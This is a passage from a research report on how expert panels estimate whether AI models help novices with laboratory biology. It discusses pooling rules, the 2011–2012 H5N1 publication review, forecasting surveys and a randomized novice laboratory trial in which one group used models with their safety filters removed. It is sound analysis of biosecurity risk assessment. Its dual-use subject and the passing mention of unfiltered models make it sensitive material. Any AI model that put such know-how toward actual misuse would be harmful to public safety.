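Dempster's and Yager's rules both multiply the experts' figures. If the weight each expert doesn't put on success counts as evidence against it, agreement on success scores 0.4 × 0.04, or 1.6%, and agreement on failure scores 0.6 × 0.96, or 57.6%. The other 40.8% is conflict. Dempster's rule drops the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief is 1.6 / 59.2, or 2.7%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which raises Plausibility to 42.4%.

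Dempster's rule gives a lower figure than either expert because it treats their judgments as independent evidence, and both think failure is more likely than success. That figure is below the 5% threshold, even though both ordinary averages are well above it. Logarithmic pooling, which Lohn recommends when experts are interpreting the same evidence, gives the same 14% as the odds-based pool.

Lohn calls these varied and sometimes strange results an important shortcoming. Experts are also still trying to put numbers on things nobody knows, and they have had less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probability. A panel can get most of the benefit by asking the two extra questions and publishing each expert's answers, without using the combination rules.

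### Someone still has to decide

One objection to reporting separate estimates is that whoever must decide whether to add safeguards can choose the expert they like. A company that wants to release its model can quote the virologist's 4%, while its critics quote the AI specialist's 40%. An average at least gives both sides the same number.

Organisers can limit this by getting the decision-maker to commit to a rule before seeing the estimates. One cautious rule would require safeguards if any expert's best guess is above the threshold. But this lets the most worried expert decide the outcome, and false alarms become more likely as the panel grows. If each of 12 experts independently has a 10% chance of wrongly giving an estimate above the threshold, there is a 72% chance that at least one will.

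A better rule would consider how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the decision-maker thinks wrongly leaving out safeguards is nine times as bad as wrongly requiring them. Safeguards are then worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that the true share of novices is above 5%. We again treat the ends of the virologist's range, 1% and 12%, as 5% and 95% quantiles, and spread the probability evenly between the best guess of 4% and the upper end. This gives about a 44% chance that the share is above 5%. The AI specialist's range starts at 10%, which implies a chance of more than 95%. Under this rule, both experts' estimates justify safeguards, although their best guesses are on opposite sides of the 5% threshold.

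The rule wouldn't settle every case. If the virologist were almost certain the share was below 5%, the decision-maker would have to judge which expert had the better explanation. A SSHAC-style panel gives that job to named evaluators who must defend their choice in writing, which makes it harder to pick whichever expert is convenient.

Organisers can also publish each expert's answers alongside a combined result. In an EPA study of deaths from fine-particle air pollution, five experts each gave a full range of estimates. The analysts reported each expert's answers separately, along with a single distribution that weighted all five equally. Doing the same for an uplift panel would give risk modellers the one figure they need and let a company or regulator see whether any of the experts would have made a different decision.

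## What earlier panels on dual-use biology did with mixed expertise

Biologists and security specialists argued about how much published science could help an attacker long before language models could answer laboratory questions. Most of these arguments concern dual-use research, whose results could be used for good or for harm. Two American panels that mixed the fields dealt with disagreement in opposite ways. A 2015 survey collected anonymous estimates and left them far apart, while a government board reviewing two bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012 had to vote. Neither had a group of AI specialists, but knowledge was divided in a similar way, since some members knew how hard the laboratory work was and others knew more about who might attempt it.

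### Fifty-nine answers about an attack

By 2015, the US government had paused funding for experiments that could make influenza viruses more dangerous, pending an analysis of their risks and benefits. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) pointed out that such an analysis first needs an estimate of how likely biological weapons are to threaten the country. In its Delphi study, 59 American experts in biosecurity and biodefence answered anonymously in two rounds.

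For one question, participants estimated the chance of a large biological attack within ten years. Their estimates varied widely, and the group did not reach a shared estimate after two rounds. Those trained as biological scientists often gave lower figures than the others.

Biologists may have given lower figures because they had spent years watching experiments fail, or because they have more to lose if fear of an attack leads to new limits on research. The two groups may also have disagreed about the number of attempts rather than the science, because the question combined the number of attempts with the chance that each one succeeds. If everyone expects five serious attempts in ten years, someone who gives each a 2% chance of success will put the chance of at least one success at about 10%, and someone who gives each a 20% chance will put it at 67%. But someone who gives each attempt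 a 2% chance would also arrive at 67% if they expected 55 attempts. Separate questions about attempts and success, like those in the later risk models from SaferAI and GovAI, would have shown which kind of disagreement it was.

The researchers chose the participants, and a list with more biologists would probably have produced a lower average.

The ten years have now passed. Given the near-zero base rate that Anterola and colleagues reported in 2026, the low estimates did slightly better. Someone who had said 5% gave what happened a 95% chance, compared with 50% for someone who had said 50%, which favours the lower estimate by only 1.9 to 1. Having 59 forecasts doesn't make the test stronger, because they were all about the same event.

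*Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government* (Watson, Watson and colleagues, 2017) also reports what participants thought about defensive laboratory research on biological threats, including its limits. The findings supported continued federal research of this kind, with review and oversight. But the researchers concluded that experts still needed to discuss what would count as a "red line", meaning research that should never be done because of safety, ethical or practical concerns, and when a topic had been studied enough to stop.

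Officials had met the same difficulty three years before the survey's results came out. At the hearing published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012), Thomas Inglesby, a physician who directed a biosecurity centre, wanted to decide in advance whether there were any lines that research should never cross. Daniel Gerstein of the Department of Homeland Security agreed that some experiments shouldn't go ahead, but he opposed fixed lines because somebody would find a way around them. An uplift panel could have the same difficulty with a phrase such as "significantly helps".

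### Two bird flu papers

Before the Senate hearing, two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 rarely infects people, but nearly 60% of people with confirmed infections had died. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. When the teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the journals should publish them.

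The board's members came from biology, medicine, national security and law. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, eight of the 22 voting members received the papers on 12 October 2011, and the rest soon joined the review. It took five and a half weeks, with hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. *The NSABB Recommendations* (Keim, 2012) adds that the board heard from experts in influenza and public health before deciding that the possible harm outweighed the benefits.

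The board advised publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government's announcement, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), called the recommendations non-binding. Paul Keim, a microbiologist and the board's acting chair, later told senators that the members had unanimously opposed full publication but split over whether to allow the shortened versions (Keim (2012), in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*).

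The people with a say changed as the case went on.

| Date | Advice on the papers | People involved |
|---|---|---|
| October to November 2011 | Publish without the methods | The board, with advice from influenza and public-health experts |
| February 2012 | Publish both in full | A World Health Organization meeting, mostly of academic influenza researchers |
| March 2012 | Publish both, Fouchier's after further changes | The board, after hearing from Fouchier, Kawaoka, health officials, journal editors, and security and intelligence officials |

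### Why the board changed its advice

In March, the board considered revised papers with new information. The 18 members who voted unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, because his team had used a less dangerous strain of virus. They split 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the reasons on each side.

| Question | Majority | Minority |
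|---|---|---|
| Would Fouchier's paper help someone misuse the work soon? | No. The altered viruses didn't appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. | Yes. They appeared to spread through the air and to be as dangerous as the natural strain. |
| Would publication help health officials track the virus? | It might, and new evidence from the field had strengthened the case. | Not soon. Changes made in a laboratory might not match those in nature, and could distract from them. |
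| What about international cooperation? | Withholding the details could damage work with other countries on preparing for a pandemic. | Cooperation is essential, but the benefits of publishing were unlikely to arrive in full in the near term. |

The first row covers a disagreement about what one set of experiments had found. Keim told the senators that the teams had used relatively few animals, so the data were not always definitive. The votes members have made public don't split neatly by profession. A microbiologist, a public-health researcher and a retired judge opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, while a virologist supported it.

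In a shorter public statement, NSABB (2012) said the additional information had changed its calculation of risks and benefits. It also mentioned a new government policy for spotting dual-use concerns during research instead of at publication.

The available choices had changed as well. In November, the members could recommend publishing part of a paper and sharing the rest with approved scientists. At the March meeting, the NIH's director told them that export rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up such a system quickly. Board member Ken Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths* that no agency was willing to take it on. That left full publication or none, so a member who thought the paper as dangerous as before could reasonably have voted to publish it. If the board had recorded each member's estimate of the danger separately from the vote, readers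 could see how much of the reversal came from new evidence and how much from fewer options.

The members also heard a classified briefing from US intelligence officials. According to Keim, many came away with the impression that full publication wouldn't appreciably increase the risk of misuse, and that withholding the papers would probably have undesirable political consequences. They couldn't check this, because the supporting evidence was classified at a higher level than the briefing. Keim told the Senate committee that the members had to take the assessment more or less on faith, and that it greatly affected their decisions.

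Every member's vote counted equally, but the briefers, who had no vote, may have had more influence than any member. If the briefing changed the minds of just three of the twelve members in the majority, the vote would have been tied 9–9 without it. A vote also doesn't show how certain a member is, and Keim said that even the twelve were uneasy.

### Whose knowledge was missing

Michael Osterholm, the public-health researcher who voted against Fouchier's paper, thought the NIH had arranged the March meeting to get the result it wanted. CIDRAP News, which is published by the centre Osterholm directs, described his leaked letter of complaint in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did the same type of research, so the board's decision would affect them. Osterholm also called the classified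 briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard, partly because it ignored the risk that irresponsible scientists would repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories.

The NIH rejected the charge in a reply from Amy Patterson, covered in CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Patterson wrote that Osterholm hadn't commented on the draft agenda or suggested other speakers. She added that the board's own members were there to provide impartial expertise, and that many of them had found the briefing thorough.

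Keim accepted that the main speakers were biased because they wanted their papers published, but he thought experienced scientists could allow for this. Board members questioned Fouchier for more than two hours. Tough questioning can expose a weak argument, but it can't make up for evidence that nobody has presented. The NIH also had an interest in the outcome, because it managed the board, had paid for the research, and funded some of the members' own work. Michael Imperiale, the virologist who voted for publication, admitted having thought about the possibility of upsetting the NIH, but said they had followed their conscience.

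Kathleen Vogel, whose study of the synthetic poliovirus experiment supported the tacit-knowledge argument, made a different criticism in *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science*, a 2014 policy brief from International Security. She argues that the board concentrated on the written details in the papers and had no way to assess the practical skill behind them. Members talked to the two lead scientists but didn't visit the laboratories or interview in depth the people who had carried out the experiments over several years. They could have explained which steps kept going wrong and how they had fixed the problems.

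Vogel also found that the intelligence agencies became involved too late, only after the board's first recommendation. Key units had no access to the papers or the board's discussions, so the board judged the threat without the analysts whose job was to assess it. Four months later, it accepted a summary from intelligence officials that it couldn't examine. Vogel proposes a standing forum where scientists, analysts and social scientists would share what they know, possibly with a mediator to point out the strengths and weaknesses of each position.

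In *Restricted Science*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014) give an example of the kind of skill a paper leaves out. At the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genetics laboratory, a specialist and a colleague carried out the same delicate procedure side by side with the same materials. The specialist succeeded about 2,000 times and the colleague 20 times. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye conclude that fears about the bird flu papers were exaggerated, and that reviewers should include someone with hands-on experience of the organism. They also cite drug companies' failure to reproduce many published medical findings, but this is weaker evidence because some of those findings may have been wrong.

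Interviews at the bench would also have had limits, because they would have shown how hard the work was for the first team, which had to discover what was possible. A second team would start with the paper, and a well-equipped state laboratory might have experienced staff of its own. In the Venter Institute example, a colleague using the same materials did a hundred times worse than a specialist but still succeeded 20 times.

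Osterholm thought the board had become too willing to publish, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye thought it had been too willing to restrict. Both criticisms concern the same missing evidence, an independent assessment of how easily other people could repeat the work. An uplift panel needs a similar assessment when it asks whether novices could finish a laboratory task with a model's instructions.

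### A decision that nobody can score

The scientists eventually published both papers in full. If nobody ever uses them in an attack, that won't show the majority was right, because the minority said the information would enable misuse, not that someone would try it. It is also impossible to observe what would have happened if the journals had left out the methods. The written findings contain no probabilities, so the members' judgments would be hard to score even if there were a clear outcome.

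One prediction that did hold up was Keim's statement to the Senate that experiments of this kind would come up again. Osterholm also wrote in his letter that Fouchier already had another result that could become the next disputed paper. By 2014, Fouchier had published a follow-up study, with a note that the NIH hadn't funded it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye see this as a sign that scientists may avoid American funding if it comes with a risk of censorship, which would put their work beyond the board's reach.

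The board could have asked for at least one checkable forecast, such as how many of ten laboratories with no connection to a research team could use its published account to get a comparably difficult but harmless procedure to work within a year. Virologists could have estimated the number from bench experience, and security specialists could have said which of the ten most resembled the laboratories they worried about. The results would have shown whether either group had misjudged how much a laboratory can learn from a written method.

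## How forecasts about AI and biology compared with results

Nobody could score the bird flu board's judgments, but researchers have since compared two sets of numerical forecasts about AI and biology with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, collected both. In one survey, people predicted when AI would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. In the other, they predicted how many beginners would finish a set of laboratory tasks with and without AI. Neither published summary lists AI specialists as a separate group, so the results are better evidence about biologists and generalists than about a full joint panel.

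### A virology test that AI passed early

The 0.3% and 1.5% figures come from the earlier survey, which the institute published in July 2025. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 27 of the 46 experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, about 11 knew only biosecurity, and about 8 only laboratory biology. Some of the experts had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity and may have known a lot about AI. The 22 superforecasters had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

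Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then again for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular level of ability by early 2026. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% in the scenario where AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants expected AI to reach this level after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, only months after the participants answered. AI had probably also gained another of the abilities, giving strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats.

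The timing also affects the risk estimates. An expert who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test must think AI has at most a 20% chance of passing by then, because that chance multiplied by 1.5% can't exceed 0.3%. Once a model has passed, an expert who still accepts the 1.5% figure must adopt it as the overall estimate.

The institute's next survey suggests that many experts wouldn't do this. It began after o3 had matched the virologists, yet its median forecaster still gave only a 0.3% chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, under a slightly broader definition that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The two samples were different, so this doesn't prove that anyone abandoned their earlier answer. But people who imagine a distant milestone may also imagine that AI has improved in many other ways by then, and many of those improvements won't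 have happened if the milestone arrives five years early. Organisers who rely on conditional forecasts should ask for the overall risk again as soon as a model meets the condition.

So far, only the forecast of the date has been checked against a result. The experts also put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, falling to 0.4% if AI companies stopped people from bypassing safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The error about the date doesn't show whether these risk estimates are too high or too low.

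### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The other survey was about the laboratory trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Kathleen Vogel, who had studied the synthetic poliovirus experiment, was on the advisory board.

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so they were closer to the biology student in the running example than to the complete beginner. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training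 in using AI before learning their group.

Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

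Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.2 |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.8 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.5 |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.1 |
| RNA measurement (extra) | 10% | 7% | 1.6 |

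The top row shows the main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance. The difference between 4 people and 5 could easily be chance. The 95% range for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The clearest benefit was in cell culture, but even there the result narrowly missed the usual 5% standard for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, with success rates of 80% for those with AI and 63% for those without. That comparison leaves out people who gave up, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks, so it deserves less weight than the main result. People with AI also finished cell culture about six days sooner on average.

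The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore looks more likely than none, but the trial wasn't designed around this analysis.

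The results also show that treating steps as independent can underestimate overall success. Multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks gives about 2% with AI and 1% without, but 5% and 7% of participants actually completed all three. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce the virus, and those who managed one of the other core tasks were more likely to manage the other.

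### What 77 forecasters expected

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters to predict what share of each trial group would finish all three core tasks. The trial's designers had made their own assumptions when choosing the sample size.

| Source | Internet only | With AI | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
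| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

Virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters all expected too many people to succeed with AI. The virologists were furthest off, with a median 35 percentage points too high for the AI group and 23 points too high for the internet group, so about two-thirds of their error was unrelated to AI. They mainly overestimated what beginners could do without supervision, perhaps because the beginners they knew had someone to ask. The superforecasters were almost exactly right about the internet group, so nearly all of their 11-point error came from expecting too much from AI. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

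The virologists made large errors, but whether they were worst at predicting uplift depends on how it is measured. In percentage points, their medians imply slightly more uplift than the superforecasters' (10 compared with 8), and both are too high. As ratios, the virologists' medians imply less uplift (1.3 compared with 2.0) and are closer to the result. The researchers' statistical model also gave a ratio of 1.3 for the core tasks, although its range was so wide that the match may be a coincidence. An organiser who wanted to give more weight to the group that predicted uplift better would have to choose a measure first.

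Even these comparisons are uncertain, because the difference between two medians can differ from the median of the individual differences. Here are three invented virologists whose medians match the real ones.

| Invented virologist | Internet only | With AI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 30 |
| B | 30% | 32% | 2 |
| C | 50% | 52% | 2 |
| Median | 30% | 40% | 2 |

The medians of the two forecasts differ by 10 points, but the median gain is only 2 points and none of the three predicted a gain of 10. The real virologists' forecasts could have differed in the same way. Organisers can avoid the problem by calculating each person's gain and ratio, then publishing the medians of those.

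Whether the trial contradicts the forecasts also depends on the measure. The 95% range for the gain runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points, which excludes every gain in the table of forecasts. But the range for the ratio includes every forecast ratio, up to 2.3. The two findings are compatible because so few people succeeded without AI. Doubling a success rate of 6.6% adds only 6.6 points, so AI could have doubled beginners' chances and still produced a smaller gain than any group expected.

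### Whether the groups really differed

The evidence that superforecasters beat the experts is fairly weak. Parry and colleagues tested each difference and found none that met the 5% standard.

| Comparison | Forecast | Medians | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists and everyone else | With AI | 40% and 20% | 0.065 |
| Virologists and everyone else | Internet only | 30% and 10% | 0.179 |
| Superforecasters and all experts | With AI | 16.2% and 40% | 0.239 |
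| Superforecasters and all experts | Internet only | 8.2% and 20% | 0.727 |

These tests compare means rather than medians, so a few extreme answers could have hidden a difference between typical members of the groups. Parry and colleagues also resampled the answers thousands of times, a method called bootstrapping. Superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists, in more than 75% of the samples, which supports this order but does not make it certain.

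Parry and colleagues scored every forecaster on 12 questions with known answers, using a rule that rewards accuracy and precision. The top 15 were 10 superforecasters and 5 biosecurity experts. If profession made no difference, the chance of all 17 virologists missing the top 15 would be about 1.5%. However, the cutoff of 15 was arbitrary, and the questions concerned a single trial, so someone who expected beginners to struggle could have done well on many of them.

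This is close to the test on unpublished uplift results that would suit Cooke's method. A panel that used the scores as weights would probably have given virologists very little influence. It would still have been too optimistic about AI, because the actual figure for the AI group was below all three groups' medians, and a weighted average of those medians can't be lower than the lowest one.

### Too low on test scores, too high on practical help

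Participants in the earlier survey expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists on a test, while those in the later survey expected it to help beginners in the laboratory more than it did. The participants were different, but both surveys drew on biologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters. The results don't show that experts are consistently too worried or too relaxed about AI.

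Underestimating test progress fits the superforecasters' general record on AI. The overestimate of the trial's effect is part of a wider pattern in research. *Forecasting Social Science* (Della Vigna and Vivalt, 2025) compared forecasts with results for 66 projects and found that forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average. Their average forecasts still distinguished larger effects from smaller ones well, so there is reason to use such forecasts but expect a smaller effect than forecasters predict.

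Knowing the test scores may have made the laboratory forecasts worse. A researcher who helped run the trial writes in METR (2026) that the result suggests the risk was lower than most experts had thought from test scores alone. An AI specialist who told a panel about o3's success would have corrected the panel's view of the model, but could also have made its estimate for beginners less accurate.

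The tacit-knowledge argument seems to explain why the scores didn't carry over, and some of the trial's evidence supports it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what a technique looks like. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI lost confidence in it, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem.

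But the designers' assumptions for each task point to another cause.

| Core task | Internet only: assumed | Internet only: actual | With AI: assumed | With AI: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| DNA assembly | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |

Cell culture depends heavily on careful handling and on recognising healthy cells by eye, so tacit knowledge should matter most in tasks like it. Yet the designers' forecasts for cell culture were nearly right for the internet group and too low for the AI group. Their largest error, almost 70 percentage points, was for DNA assembly with AI. That task required information as well as manual skill, because success depended partly on choosing the right DNA pieces and materials.

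*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes SecureBio and RAND's analysis of participants' conversations with AI. Models from mid-2025 often gave incorrect advice, including the wrong DNA pieces and the wrong assembly method, while a 2026 model recommended the correct ones. This weakens the sceptics' case, because better advice might have helped some beginners without any extra practice. But the newer model's correct recommendations don't show how many more beginners would finish.

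Chan and colleagues compare the trial with the computer-based study in which AI made novices much more accurate, and suggest that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. The division is less clear for DNA assembly, because the physical task began with a digital one. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on inexperience for protection, because they think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. In the trial, more than half of the people without AI learned to keep cells alive, but few finished all the core tasks. A panel should therefore specify which skills an attack would require before treating the low completion rate as reassuring.

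### How the result changed estimates of risk

Three months after the first round, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result and asked them again how likely a large human-caused outbreak was in 2028. Of the 77 original participants, 65 replied. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

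These changes are small, given that the median forecaster had expected five times as many people with AI to succeed as did. The trial used models from 2025 while the question was about 2028, which could explain the small changes if forecasters expected AI to become much more helpful by then. But the median forecaster expected only 11% of an AI group to succeed even in 2030.

A better explanation is that beginners' laboratory skill is only one part of the risk, as in Righetti's model of bioterrorism. The definition of a human-caused outbreak also included accidents, which could happen in a professional laboratory without any help from AI. The forecasters' answers to hypothetical questions fit this explanation. If a future trial found that people succeeded five times as often with AI (25%) as without it (5%), the median risk estimate would little more than double, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

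The estimates also moved closer together. In the original survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold range. In the second survey, Parry and colleagues asked about the risk under different future trial results and found much narrower ranges. However, the forecasters had seen one another's predictions as well as the trial result. Some may have learned from the trial while others moved towards the group, and there is no way to tell these effects apart from the survey data. The outbreak question won't have an answer until the end of 2028.

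### Predictions for another trial

Most forecasters also lowered their expectations for future trials. For a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, the median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 6% to 7.5%. For a repeat in 2030, the median was 11% and the middle half ranged from 8% to 15%.

The 2026 range of 6% to 7.5% is so narrow that, in a group of 77, it contains only one possible result, five people succeeding. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, chance would typically move the observed rate by about 3 percentage points. The range shows how much the forecasters' best guesses differed, not how uncertain each forecaster was, so it isn't a prediction that the result will fall inside it.

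The forecasts may also be too low. They are close to the 6.6% success rate of the internet group in the original trial, which implies almost no benefit from AI in 2026. Forecasters made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues reported that newer models gave better advice on DNA assembly. They may have overcorrected after expecting too much from the 2025 models, and repeated the earlier mistake of underestimating how fast AI improves.

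A repeat of the same size could easily miss a real improvement. At the observed success rates, the original trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the 90% reliability the designers wanted would take roughly 350 people per group. Recruiting that many could be difficult. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to end up with 527 usable teams, and their participants only had to write plans. Researchers could get more information from fewer people by measuring progress through each step, though a panel couldn't tell from a small improvement at each step how many people would finish.

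Active Site intends to repeat the trial, and METR recommends running new ones about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. METR regards finding skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money, partly because adding another AI model costs little once the participants are in place. Even at that pace, new models will come out between trials, as several did during the first one.

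Panels will therefore still need a way to estimate what people can do from test scores. In October 2026, Stephen Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia received $3.4 million to study how well those scores track real laboratory ability, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026). Data of that kind could shift the debate between an AI specialist and a virologist from whether a higher score should raise an estimate of beginners' success to how much it should.

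## Whether discussion carries knowledge from one field to another

A virologist may know which step beginners usually get wrong, while an AI specialist may know that the newest model can guide them through it. A panel needs both facts, and most procedures for combining estimates rely on discussion to share them. But the estimates alone don't show whether panelists learned from the discussion. Someone may change an estimate only because they assumed the other side knew better, or keep it because they either weighed the other side's case and rejected it or ignored it.

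The final estimates don't show what happened in the discussion. Suppose 5% of novices would finish the laboratory task, and the AI specialist and the virologist again start with estimates of 40% and 4%. The table shows three ways their discussion could go.

| Discussion | AI specialist | Virologist | Gap | Average | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 40% | 4% | 36 points | 22% | 17 points |
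| Both compromise | 25% | 19% | 6 points | 22% | 17 points |
| The AI specialist learns where beginners fail | 10% | 4% | 6 points | 7% | 2 points |
| The virologist defers to the AI specialist | 40% | 34% | 6 points | 37% | 32 points |

The gap shrinks to 6 points in all three cases. Compromise leaves the error in the average unchanged, learning nearly eliminates it, and deference almost doubles it. Organisers rarely know the true figure, so they usually can't tell from a narrower gap whether the estimates have improved. Hanea and colleagues cite reviews of Delphi that found estimates can converge over several rounds without becoming more accurate.

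### Paying people to persuade each other

The 2022 tournament on existential risk gave experts and superforecasters a reason to share what they knew. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run it, says that teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and that the organisers paid cash prizes to people who did well. Participants wrote more than five million words. They debated in mixed teams, then saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise their own again.

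Their median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 changed as follows.

| | Before any contact | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Difference | 5.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Ratio | 12 | 8 |

The gap more than halved in percentage points, but the AI experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts accounted for all the narrowing, since the superforecasters moved slightly further away from them. Karger gives the change little weight and calls persuasion "largely a wash". The change is statistically significant only if the forecasts were independent, and growing attention to AI safety at the time may have reassured the experts.

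Dropout could also have changed the medians, even if nobody changed their mind. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* puts the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Organisers should therefore compare the first and last estimates of the people who stayed.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side changed the other's views much in four months. They find this less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially on questions too distant for a wrong answer to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. These participants also overestimated other people's forecasts of long-term AI risk.

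Karger describes two kinds of exchange. In one, an expert cited a philosopher's book as the basis for a forecast. A superforecaster replied that this was only one person's opinion, and the argument went nowhere. In the other, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had forgotten, and the teammate revised their forecast. The teammate could check the fact, whereas the superforecaster was being asked to defer to an authority.

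The format probably made learning harder. One participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. They also recalled that their team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another participant had wanted to set up calls to examine assumptions.

### Looking for the question that would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more support. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament. The groups differed in how worried they were about AI, so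 the study didn't test AI specialists against biologists.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Moderators ran about 35 one-hour video calls, each between one sceptic and one concerned participant. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

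Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and none raised them. The reasons they gave weaken the case that discussion had slightly persuaded them. Three cited how governments and the public were responding to AI risk, which was news from outside the project. One had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans appeared, one now thought it more likely that AI would take control without causing a catastrophe of this kind, and one gave no reason.

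The main task was to find "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change people's views about 2100. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 into questions for quick ten-minute forecasts and developed four for closer study, which took about an hour each. Participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and what the risk would be after one. The organisers then worked out the risk after a "no" from

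current risk = chance of yes × risk if yes + chance of no × risk if no

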